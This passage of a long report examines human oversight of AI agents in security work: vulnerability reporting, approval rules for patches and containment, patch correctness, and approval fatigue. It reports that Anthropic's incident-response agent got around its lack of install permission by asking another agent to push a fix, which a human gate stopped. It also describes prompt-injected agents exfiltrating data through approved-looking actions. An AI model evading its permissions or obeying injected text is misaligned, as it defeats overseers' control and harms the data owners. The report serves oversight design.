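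If every real bug counts as a true positive, 41 of the 45 reports were right, or 91%. If only vulnerabilities count, the figure is 11%. Anthropic's high confirmation rate and the complaints from maintainers can therefore both be accurate. An ordinary bug can go on a public list where any contributor can fix it, but a suspected vulnerability needs confidential attention from a few trusted people, who have the least time. Reporting 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities sends all of them to those few people.

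### Other ways to divide the checking

Before XBOW's security team reviewed the agent's reports for HackerOne, automated validators tried to confirm each flaw. For example, if the agent reported that it could run its own script on a website, a validator opened the site in a browser to see whether the script ran.

In *The Road to Top 1*, XBOW says it submitted nearly 1,060 vulnerability reports. Of the 886 with an outcome, the recipients had resolved or accepted 433, about half. Another 208 were duplicates, 209 were "informative", a label for reports that don't require a fix, and 36 did not apply. These figures contradict XBOW's claim that the companies receiving the reports confirmed every submission as a real, actionable issue.

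XBOW's reviewers could hardly have prevented most of the duplicates, because they couldn't see the companies' private records. They had a better chance of preventing the informative reports, many of which broke rules a company had set for its program, such as not accepting flaws in third-party software. Reviewers still need to read those rules, because testing whether an attack works doesn't show whether a report follows them. These companies had at least invited reports from strangers, which many open-source maintainers never did. In August 2025, Waisman announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025) that XBOW would focus on testing its customers' software before release, where the customer that requests the test also fixes the flaws.

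In Patch the Planet, a joint project of OpenAI and Trail of Bits, security engineers first ask the maintainers what help they want and then use OpenAI's models to search the code. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says that Trail of Bits engineers manually reviewed every security issue before submitting it. They reproduced the flaw, compared it with the project's documentation, removed duplicates and corrected the severity. These checks answer most of the five questions, and the initial conversation helps with the ones that outsiders find hardest. The engineers also write patches, but the maintainers decide which to accept and how to disclose the flaw.

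The maintainers' comments that Trail of Bits published are favorable, but the firm chose them. One maintainer compares the firm's findings with other AI-generated reports, which usually identify a real bug but are "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". This matches curl's experience. OpenAI doesn't say how many findings the engineers rejected, so it is hard to judge how much of the improvement came from their review.

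In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects and proposed 64 code changes, 37 of which the maintainers had accepted by the announcement. By November 2026, the project covered 72 codebases and 2,055 reported issues. Engineers had written patches for 679 of these issues, and maintainers had accepted patches for 472, or 23% of all those reported. That is nearly twice the share of reported flaws patched in Anthropic's program, but the comparison is rough. These maintainers had signed up for help, and the total includes bugs that aren't vulnerabilities as well as Trail of Bits reports closed during triage.

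Even here, two-thirds of the issues were still waiting for someone to write a patch, and only 207 had a patch from the engineers awaiting a maintainer's decision. Maintainers can act quickly if they have the time. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of receiving a group of private reports.

### Who does the remaining work

Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they would have time to design patches. Removing false reports would help these maintainers only a little, because they lack the time to fix real flaws. Stenberg likewise describes a flood of good reports from researchers who use AI well.

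When most findings are valid, reviewing them before they reach the maintainer can take more time than it saves. Suppose 94 of every 100 findings are valid, as at Anthropic's firms, and a maintainer needs an hour to judge an unreviewed report. If the firm also needs an hour to review each finding, it spends 100 hours, and removing the six false ones saves the maintainer six hours. Clear reports with working tests might halve the time the maintainer needs for the other 94, which would save another 47 hours, for a total of 53.

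Review can still be worthwhile, since Anthropic can hire more reviewers but a volunteer project may not find another expert. It is also more valuable when the labels are less accurate. Under the same one-hour assumption, correct labels on curl's 45 reports would have saved its security team 40 hours. But once most reports are accurate, the sender can help more by writing patches and tests than by doing more filtering. Without these, adding reviewers at Anthropic would mainly move findings from its own queue to the maintainers'.

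When findings are reported more slowly, they wait with the reporter instead of in the maintainers' inbox. Anthropic's policy is to contact a project before sending it many findings and try to agree on a pace that it can sustain. This keeps the inbox manageable, but maintainers remain unaware of flaws that they might have fixed first. Meanwhile, Garrity warns, attackers may discover the same flaws.

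Sending the most dangerous flaws first would reduce that risk, but it depends on accurate ratings. In the May data, only 62.4% of the findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical were valid and still rated high or critical after review. If a project had relied on the model's ratings, more than a third of the findings it treated as urgent would have been invalid or less severe. If reviewers have time for only part of the work, correcting the model's high and critical ratings is probably the best use of it.

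Anthropic will shorten its 90-day disclosure deadline for vulnerabilities reported from January 1, 2027. It aims to publish details after 30 days if the severity is high or critical and after 45 days otherwise, or once a patch is out. It may allow 14 more days if the maintainer is making progress, and it will generally accept the maintainer's view of the severity. In May, Anthropic reported that high and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws it had reported. The average therefore probably covers the fastest cases and is only weak evidence that 30 days is enough.

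Recipients can also make senders do some of the work. GitHub, for example, requires people who report flaws in its own products to validate any tool's output first. Reports in categories GitHub has ruled out can damage the sender's reputation on HackerOne. A large company can enforce such rules more easily than a small volunteer project, which would still have to read a report to know whether the sender had followed the rules.

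Vulnerabilities tend to get fixed faster when the organization that runs the scan also owns the code. Anthropic says that in the first three weeks of a scanning service for business customers, people used Claude to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. It says this was fast largely because the companies were fixing their own software and did not have to wait for volunteers.

AI developers have begun to pay for some of the work their reports create. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and about 18 other organizations launched Akrites in June 2026 to give critical open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has set aside $35 million in Claude credits for organizations that help maintainers secure their projects. The credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but someone who knows the project still has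 to decide whether each patch is safe to install.

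## Choosing which fixes and containment actions need approval

Installing a patch or cutting off a computer changes a working system, so a mistake can stop people from working or let an attacker in. A team could apply the cost rule for approvals to each action, but it rarely has good estimates for a single case. It is more practical to decide in advance, for each common kind of action, whether a person should start it, approve it or check it afterwards.

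### A sorting procedure

The team takes one kind of action, such as updating an outside library, and answers four questions in order:

1. Can the team undo the action, and would undoing it also repair the harm from a mistake? If not, a person must approve it.
2. How many systems would a mistake affect before someone noticed? If the number is large and the team can't start with a small group, a person must approve the action.
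3. Would the automatic checks catch the ways in which this kind of action usually goes wrong? If so, the system acts alone and people review its work afterwards.
4. If the checks are weaker than that, can a person decide before an attacker does serious damage? If so, a person must approve the action. If there is time only for a quick look, someone on duty gets a veto. If there isn't even time for that, the system acts at once and a person checks every case soon afterwards.

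Urgency comes last because an attacker can create it. An attacker who set off the right alarms could cause a system that acts too quickly to disable the accounts of the people who would respond to the attack.

Some urgent actions will still need approval under the first two questions. For these, the team should look for a smaller step that it can undo, such as switching off one feature, and sort that step separately. The system can take the smaller step while the larger one awaits approval.

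The next table applies the procedure to four cases.

| Action | Can the team undo a mistake? | What it affects | Automatic checks | Time available | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update of an outside library | Yes, with precautions against malicious versions | A few systems at first | Good | Days | After-the-fact review |
| Patch to login code | No, if a stranger has already copied data | Every account | Weak on security errors | Hours or days | Approver |
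| Isolating one laptop | Yes, in minutes | One user | Moderate | Minutes or less | After-the-fact review of every case |
| Disabling an administrator's account | Yes, if another administrator can log in | One account, sometimes several services | Weak | Minutes | Veto, after an immediate sign-out |

Local facts can change these answers. For example, a laptop that controls a factory machine should not be on the list for automatic isolation.

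### Why a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong

An agent normally checks its patch by building the program, repeating the attack that exposed the flaw, and running the project's own tests. A correct patch should pass all three checks. But *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that two patches that pass the same checks can differ greatly in whether they repair the cause of the flaw.

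In the invoice case, suppose the agent read the forbidden file by starting the file name with "../", which means "go up one folder". A patch that rejects such names blocks this attack and passes every test of ordinary uploads. An attacker may still be able to read the file by giving its full path.

People make similar mistakes. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 fix to plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. To keep every unpacked file inside a chosen folder, the developers checked that each file's path started with the folder's path. But the path of a folder named "target" is also the start of the path of a neighboring folder named "target_EVIL", so an attacker could still write files outside the chosen folder. The developers closed this gap more than nine years later.

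The US defense research agency DARPA tested AI-written patches at scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, where seven finalists' systems had to find and patch flaws without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organizers also checked the patches by hand after the competition, so a patch had to do more than block the attack and pass the tests.

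*SoK* (2026), an analysis of the final, reports that the winner, Team Atlanta, got 16% of its patches wrong and the runner-up, Trail of Bits, got 21% wrong. Two other teams got more than two-thirds wrong, mostly because they submitted bursts of bad patches for a few flaws. Shellphish got none wrong, probably in part because it filtered its patches strictly and tested each patched program with random inputs for five minutes.

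The analysis also tested two simpler agents, which used models from 2025, on the same flaws. Experts then examined the patches that had passed every automatic check. They judged 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from an agent called MultiRetrieval (46%) to be wrong. Some patches hid the symptom, for example by limiting how often an endless loop could repeat instead of removing its cause. Others closed only one route to the flaw or introduced a new bug. One stopped a crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of images. The experts spent about a person-week checking each agent's patches, or roughly 45 minutes per patch, while the model charges were $2 to $4 per patch.

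An agent can find some of these errors by trying to get past the patch. In an experiment by Iranmanesh and colleagues, one agent tried to build an exploit for each of 101 known vulnerabilities, another wrote a patch to block it, and the first then looked for a different way to exploit the same flaw. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, the first agent exploited 99 of the vulnerabilities and later got past the patch in 41 cases, though some of the new exploits may have been minor variations of the old ones. Across four models, the bypass rate ranged from 31% to 47%.

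Each successful attack became another test that the next version of the patch had to pass. This raised the final patches' block rate from 78% to 85% on attacks that people had prepared separately. The average cost per flaw rose from $0.45 to $2.09, still far less than the cost of an engineer's time.

Two people also reviewed each patch that passed the automatic checks. They rejected 26 of 92 patches from GPT-5.6-luna and 1 of 99 from Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 98 Haiku patches they accepted, 22 failed to block at least one attack that the official fix blocks. The reviewers were working from a checklist of side effects and new risks, not trying to break the patches. A team that uses only human review or only automated attacks will therefore miss mistakes that the other would catch.

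Reviewers can't always tell whether a patch is right. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports an audit of 877 AI-written fixes for ordinary bugs, all of which had passed a benchmark's tests. When the auditors ran the rest of the projects' tests, 68 proved wrong. Further tests found 215 more that behaved differently from the developers' own fixes. The auditors examined a sample of 77 fixes that behaved differently and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but couldn't decide about the other 51. This can happen when the intended behavior is unclear, so the best approver is someone who knows what the program is supposed to do.

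Passing tests of normal behavior is especially weak evidence that a security patch works. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), 319 AI-written patches for Java vulnerabilities scored 0.83 on average for keeping the program working but only 0.25 for fixing the flaw. No patch for an input-validation flaw succeeded, and the invoice case is close to that category. Patches can also add new vulnerabilities. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025), which studied older models, recommends putting patches through the usual code review. The best models of late 2026 probably make fewer mistakes than those studied, but passing tests of normal behavior is still weak evidence that a patch fixes the flaw.

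Patches to login code need an approver because mistakes in them can be serious. A patch might stop one way of guessing passwords but accidentally let former employees sign in again. The usual tests could easily miss this, and rolling back the patch would not recover data already copied. If the flaw is urgent and users have another way to sign in, the system can switch off the affected sign-in method at once and call an engineer who knows the code.

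### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, a team installs a change on a few systems, watches them for crashes and errors, and then installs it on larger groups. Engineers often call the first group the canary. If something goes wrong, the team rolls the change back by restoring the previous version. With 10,000 computers, it might update 10, then 100, then 1,000, then the rest. If the update crashes the first group, the team has 10 computers to repair instead of 10,000.

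The security company CrowdStrike did not do this with an update it released on July 19, 2024. The update contained new detection rules for Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows. One rule needed a 21st input, but Falcon supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), earlier rules and tests had accepted any value in the 21st position, so they never exposed the mismatch. The program that validated updates wrongly assumed that Falcon would supply all 21 inputs. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it crashed Windows. The Hacker News (2024) reported that millions of devices were affected.

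CrowdStrike had released the update because it trusted the validator and similar updates had worked before, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports. CrowdStrike sent a corrected file less than 90 minutes later, but computers that had already crashed could not download it, so staff had to repair them one by one. By July 29, about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online.

A human approver would probably not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, because the update resembled earlier ones and had passed its checks. A trial on a few computers would very likely have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged deployment, with a waiting period after each group, and lets customers choose when and where they receive these updates. The outage also shows that a team needs to test its rollback on a system that the change has broken, because having the old file is little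 help if the computer can't start.

Staging works only if it covers every change, including small ones that seem harmless. In December 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was gradually rolling out a firewall change to protect customers from a critical flaw in the web software React (Cloudflare, 2025). Its engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they turned off the tool through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. This triggered a years-old bug and affected websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The servers could still receive new settings, so the engineers ended the outage after about 25 minutes.

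A staged rollout is good at revealing crashes but poor at revealing security errors. If a login patch leaves a vulnerability open, the first ten servers will look healthy unless someone attacks them during the trial. Staging also delays protection for the last group, so a team should put the systems most exposed to attack in an early group and shorten the waits between groups when attacks are under way.

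Routine library updates suit this method because a program that stops working is easy to notice, but a malicious update is harder to spot. In its Threat Hunting Report, CrowdStrike (2026) says attackers linked to North Korea poisoned 131 trusted packages for AI software. A poisoned package can steal passwords as soon as someone installs it, and the attackers still have those passwords after the update is rolled back.

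A team can reduce this risk by first installing and testing updates in an isolated environment that holds no passwords. It can also wait several days before using a new version, so that others have time to discover a bad one. With both precautions, it can install routine updates automatically and review a sample later. An update that fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting should skip the wait, and a person should approve that exception.

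### Code changes that companies approve automatically

Several companies already let software approve some code changes. The descriptions below come from the companies themselves, some of which sell AI tools for writing or reviewing code.

Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, according to its deputy security chief, Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Anthropic divides its code into tiers by risk. People must approve changes to critical or regulated code, which includes every change in some codebases. For other code, several AI agents review every change, each looking for a particular kind of problem. Anthropic logs every automatic approval with its reasons, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes.

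Clinton doesn't say what share of changes skips human approval, how large the sample is or how many errors it has revealed. Anthropic was more cautious when it launched a code-review product for customers in March 2026. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* explains that the product doesn't approve changes because "that's still a human call".

Clinton also describes an agent that got around the intent of its restrictions. When an alert comes in, Anthropic's incident-response agent reads the production logs, looks for the cause and sometimes writes a fix. It can also write documents and post in company channels, but it can't install fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent on Slack to push a fix. The other agent could write code, but a human review gate stopped the change.

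Clinton concludes that an agent's access to other agents must count as part of its permissions. The sorting procedure should therefore attach the approval requirement to the action, not to a particular agent, so that if installing a fix requires approval, it does so whichever agent asks.

*AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, reports that a review agent approves more than 19% of the company's code changes without a human reviewer. The agent refuses large changes, and any engineer can ask for a human review. In a pilot of over 100 changes, engineers did not have to reverse any change the agent had approved.

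Intercom also found that engineers reversed 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. But these figures group changes by who wrote them, not by who approved them, and the agents may have received easier tasks. Intercom adds that people had approved all the product changes that caused past outages. This is weak evidence against human review if people approved nearly every change at the time.

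In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the web-hosting company Vercel describes using a language model to label each code change as high or low risk. Changes to login, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure count as high risk and always need human review. Engineers later reversed none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people had reviewed, so review made no measurable difference to the reversal rate.

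This is good evidence for skipping approval on styling and documentation changes. It is weaker evidence about security, because engineers reverse a change only after noticing a problem, and a change that lets one customer read another's invoices may stay in place for months. Vercel's classifier also labeled 8% of security changes as low risk when they should have gone to a person. Vercel partly makes up for this with fixed rules that require a person to review any change to certain parts of the code.

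Fixed rules based on what a change touches are easier to check than a model's judgment. Stark describes a list at the software company Ona that bars automatic approval of changes to databases, infrastructure, login, permissions, audit logs and monitoring. Logs and monitoring belong on the list because people need them to find mistakes afterwards.

The size of a change is a less reliable guide to whether it needs approval. *Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a system at one company that requires human review for changes of more than 200 lines. Large changes are harder to check, but the faulty plexus-utils fix depended on a single comparison.

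The same system lets some tasks proceed automatically if their confidence score is at least 0.83. The score measures how closely the wording of two task descriptions matches, so it indicates whether the system has identified the right task but not whether the fix is safe. Of ten security tasks, the system completed six by itself, people fixed two, and policy decisions closed the other two. Ten tasks are too few to show that the threshold works.

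### Containment and authority granted in advance

Containment is often more urgent than patching because the attacker is already inside. Security companies measure breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first computer to another. CrowdStrike's Global Threat Report (2026) gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025 and 27 seconds for the fastest one. These figures come from intrusions that CrowdStrike observed, so they may not represent all attacks.

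Suppose an alert arrives ten minutes after a break-in and a reviewer takes 15 minutes to approve isolating the laptop. The approval would come four minutes before an average intruder moved to other systems, but the fastest intruder would have moved before the alert arrived. Breakout times show why speed matters, but they don't measure how often automatic isolation stops an attack or cuts off an innocent user.

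Isolation typically blocks all of a laptop's connections except the one to the security tool, so the team can investigate remotely and reconnect the laptop within minutes if the alert was false. One mistaken isolation does little harm, but many add up. In the earlier example of a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, the agent wrongly flagged about 100 harmless alerts. If each led to an hour of isolation, employees would lose about 100 working hours a day, while the agent stopped at most nine attacks.

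The system should isolate laptops automatically only on strong evidence, such as a program rapidly encrypting files. It also needs a limit on how many laptops it can isolate in an hour, in case a rule is faulty or someone manipulates the agent. In a real outbreak, that could let the attack spread, so someone on call must be able to raise the limit immediately.

An attacker can do more damage with an administrator's account than with an ordinary laptop, but disabling the account by mistake also does more harm. It could stop services that depend on the account or lock out the person dealing with an attack. False alarms are also likely, because administrators routinely change permissions and log in to many servers, as attackers often do.

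Before disabling an administrator's account, the system can take the smaller step of signing it out everywhere and requiring a new login with a physical security key. The real administrator loses a minute or two, while an intruder who has only the password can't get back in. The system then warns the person on call that it will disable the account in five minutes. That person can phone the administrator and stop the action if the activity was legitimate. This veto works only while someone is on call. The company also needs an emergency account that no automatic rule can disable.

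Both arrangements depend on authority that the company grants before an attack. A manager approves a written rule, and the system may then act within it. The rule should list the permitted actions, the evidence they require, the systems they exclude and the people who can reverse them. It should have an expiry date, so someone reconsiders it as the company's systems change. Because the manager approves the rule without seeing the particular laptop, the rule must be narrow and someone must check each case afterwards.

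People also need authority in advance, because an analyst on the night shift may know that a server is leaking data but lack permission to take it offline. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) recommends deciding beforehand who can authorize emergency steps, such as taking a service offline or blocking part of the network, and how quickly. It also suggests rehearsing a week with five simultaneous incidents, which would show whether the plan depends too much on one person.

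### Anthropic's advice on patches and containment

In the same guidance, from April 2026, Anthropic recommends installing patches and restarting systems automatically where the risk of an outage is acceptable. It argues that manual approval adds delay, "and delay is now the primary risk". But during an incident, it wants people to decide on containment, disclosure and customer communication.

If urgency were the only consideration, this advice should be reversed, because intruders can spread within half an hour, while Anthropic's target is to patch internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available.

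Part of the difference is that some actions can't be undone. A company can't take back a statement to customers or a public announcement of a breach, so a person should approve both. The advice on automatic patching is also narrower than the sentence about delay suggests. It mostly concerns updates that vendors have already released, and applies only where an outage would be tolerable. When a model writes a new patch, Anthropic still expects a developer to review it, so the guidance doesn't support letting an agent change login code without approval.

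The advice on containment is harder to reconcile with the argument about delay. A person should usually decide whether to take a customer-facing service offline, because the disruption may be serious and the decision may depend on facts the agent doesn't have. But isolating one laptop is easier to undo than many patches and often more urgent, so by Anthropic's own reasoning the system should do it at once. The advice and the argument are compatible if people make the larger containment decisions themselves and approve narrow rules in advance for the smaller ones.

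Delay is also not always the primary risk. A 24-hour target leaves time for a one-hour review, especially if an agent has already tested the patch and prepared the evidence. Anthropic's example of a harmful delay is a two-week approval cycle, which a company can fix by having an approver on call, without giving up approval.

### The case for approving every consequential action

The system in *Agentic VM* (Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It ranks vulnerabilities and recommends fixes, but a person must approve every action that is destructive or affects a live system.

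The best argument for requiring approval for every change to a live system is that sorting changes by risk can go wrong. CrowdStrike treated its 2024 update as routine, and Vercel's classifier labeled some security changes as low risk. A hijacked agent might also describe a dangerous change as harmless. With this rule, fewer such mistakes would let a change skip human review. The rule also makes one person clearly responsible for each decision. The case of Anthropic's incident-response agent also supports the rule. The agent's limited permissions did not stop it from asking another agent for help, but the human approval step stopped the fix.

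Requiring approval for everything, however, leaves people less attention for dangerous changes. When Vercel required approval for every change, people approved more than half without a comment. After it stopped requiring approval for low-risk changes, the average wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 to 9 hours. The share of reviews that raised security concerns rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The new risk labels may explain part of that rise, since reviewers could use them to decide where to look. Even so, the results suggest that people reviewed risky changes better once they had fewer low-risk ones to approve.

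Whether people can approve every action therefore depends partly on how many there are. In one test, Arifin and colleagues' system reduced 3,983 scanner findings to 82 high-priority ones. If each led to a fix that took 20 minutes to review, approving them all would take about 27 hours. A small team could do that over two weeks, but not if a similar list arrived every day.

Requiring human approval for every consequential action is reasonable for an organization that makes few changes, or one where an outage could endanger people, such as a hospital. Even a hospital should consider letting the system isolate an ordinary office laptop without approval, because ransomware could spread during the wait to computers that patients depend on.

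## Designing the approval request so that the person checks it

Approval stops a bad action only if the reviewer notices that it is bad. Approval fatigue means that a person checks requests less carefully after answering many similar ones. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes how people with approval fatigue "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". A poorly written request can also lead to a bad approval, because even an attentive reviewer can't judge an effect that the request doesn't show. A team therefore has to control both how many requests it sends and what each one contains.

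### Why more requests can mean less protection

Suppose agents propose 300 actions a day, 10 of them bad. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 30% of the bad actions when reading all 300 requests, but 90% when reading only 20.

If the team sends all 300 actions to the reviewer, the reviewer stops three of the ten bad ones. Alternatively, an automatic filter could rank the actions by risk, send the riskiest 20 to the reviewer and let the other 280 take effect. The result then depends on how many of the bad actions are among those 20.

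| What the reviewer sees | Bad actions among them | Share caught | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
| Riskiest 20, excellent filter | 10 | 90% | 9.0 |
| Riskiest 20, fair filter | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Riskiest 100, fair filter | 8 | 73% | 5.8 |
| Riskiest 20, poor filter | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

Sending 20 actions is better than sending all 300 if the filter sends the reviewer more than a third of the bad ones, because 90% of a third is 30%. With the poor filter, the reviewer reads carefully but never sees eight of the ten bad actions, so the team would do better to send everything.

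The row for 100 requests assumes that the catch rate falls in a straight line between 20 and 300. With a fair filter, the person stops more bad actions at 100 requests than at either 20 or 300. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues more generally that the safest number of requests is lower than "escalate everything" would produce, and that a system that asks 500 times a day can be less safe than one that asks five times.

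Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. Someone who can influence what an agent reads might trigger a hundred harmless requests and then a harmful one. A daily cap prevents this only if requests above the cap wait or go to another reviewer. If they take effect automatically, the attacker only has to reach the cap with harmless requests before triggering the harmful one.

### How scrutiny declines

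Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of whether people check approval requests. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask for permission before it runs a command. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work with it and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

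Anthropic also ran an automatic check on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so also requiring a tester's approval would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. A person who reads the same text as the automatic check may catch very little of what the check misses.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automatic check. The testers also were not risking their own code, so an engineer responsible for a live system might be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

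People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single step, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. This may be because plans are wrong more often, but a person can also judge a whole proposal more easily than one command out of sixty. In the invoice case, the agent should therefore send one request about the finished patch instead of one for each command.

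*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests for a similar decline in everyday work. The study covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code changes in open-source projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

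Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers would have found fewer problems, so they would have approved more and commented less even without habituation.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher, since few people like to admit it. Most respondents (77%) said they look more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain higher privileges.

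Many tools offer an "always allow" button to reduce the number of requests. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 deployed agent systems and found that 15 ask for approval as the agent works. They warn that each "always allow" expands the agent's permissions, and that none of the systems has a systematic way to narrow them. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system should therefore not treat a long run of approvals as evidence that the person wants it to stop asking.

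Wang and colleagues also argue that people are indispensable because only they know what they intended. Anthropic's experiment does not refute this, because its planted commands were clearly dangerous from the text alone and so suited an automatic check. A person is more likely than an automatic check to know facts about the business, such as whether customers need accented letters in their file names. But Wang and colleagues also credit approval requests with strong protection because nothing sensitive happens without consent, and a 13.6% catch rate shows that consent can guarantee little protection.

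### A randomized study of permission methods

People can give poor answers to even a short series of approval requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of giving an AI assistant permission. The 113 participants were US adults who did not work in the software industry and were not recruited as security analysts. Each supervised a simulated day of email, travel and shopping in which the assistant proposed 18 actions. The task required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach (actions beyond the task), such as reading the person's bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

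- In the runtime-approval group (34 people), participants approved or denied every action as it came up.
- In the automatic-review group (44), a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- In the advance-rules group (35), participants began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The system then asked about an action only if the rule was "ask".

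The runtime-approval group approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions (40.3%). Some of these approvals may have been sensible. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed and many people would welcome. Without that call, the approval rate falls to 32%.

The automatic-review group had an excellent filter, like the one in the earlier example. It sent participants every bad action and cut the number of requests from 18 to 10, yet they approved 46.1% of the overreach. Eighteen requests in a few minutes may be too few to cause much fatigue, so removing eight may not have helped much.

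Rules written in advance gave the weakest protection. In the initial randomized sample of 94 people, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions at runtime. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 10 to 40 points. Yan later recruited more people for the rules group alone, so the full sample is not fully random. The gap in that sample was 20 points.

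The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that the system asked them about. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that took effect in this group. In 24 of the 56 cases where participants had said beforehand that the assistant should never do something, they approved it when asked. The study doesn't show why people who wrote rules approved more than the others did. People in all three groups felt equally in control.

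Security staff may judge overreach better than these participants, especially when their own company's data is at stake. But for them too, a rule like "never send customer records outside the company" removes the need to review each case, while "ask before sending customer records" adds requests to the queue. Every private-data action in Yan's simulation was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything the task required, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

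### Requests that don't show the effect

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or had weaknesses that would let them do so. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what would happen; some involved both. These counts show how review fails but not how often, because people rarely report an approval that went well.

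One typical request asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py". The command is short and looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. In another case, the coding agent Codex showed its user a dense line of shell commands that only changed "hello" to "replaced" in one file. The request could have shown that change.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of the files the agent actually changed, instead of guessing the effect from a command. The system also asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed the damage and reversed it, and in the other 3 the changes were still held for the user to review. The tests don't show how often a person would spot a bad change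 in the list.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests the reviewer's side of the approval request. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, and only the file's history shows that the action breaks the user's instruction.

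Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four versions of the request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
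| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The overall improvement is large, but only 20 people used each version, so the gain from any single step could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this for the last step, where the adjusted difference was 8 points and the plausible range included zero. Even with the best version, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They would probably do worse in real work, where unsafe requests are much rarer than the one in two in this study.

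The fuller versions each took 17 to 22 seconds longer to answer. That adds six or seven minutes a day for 20 requests, but 85 to 110 minutes for 300. Detailed requests are therefore practical only if the team also limits how many there are.

A statement of the effect can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to supply such statements, and it flagged 107 of 120 unsafe test cases. In the other 13, a reviewer might have seen a reassuring or incomplete summary. Nobody in the experiment saw a false summary, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice one.

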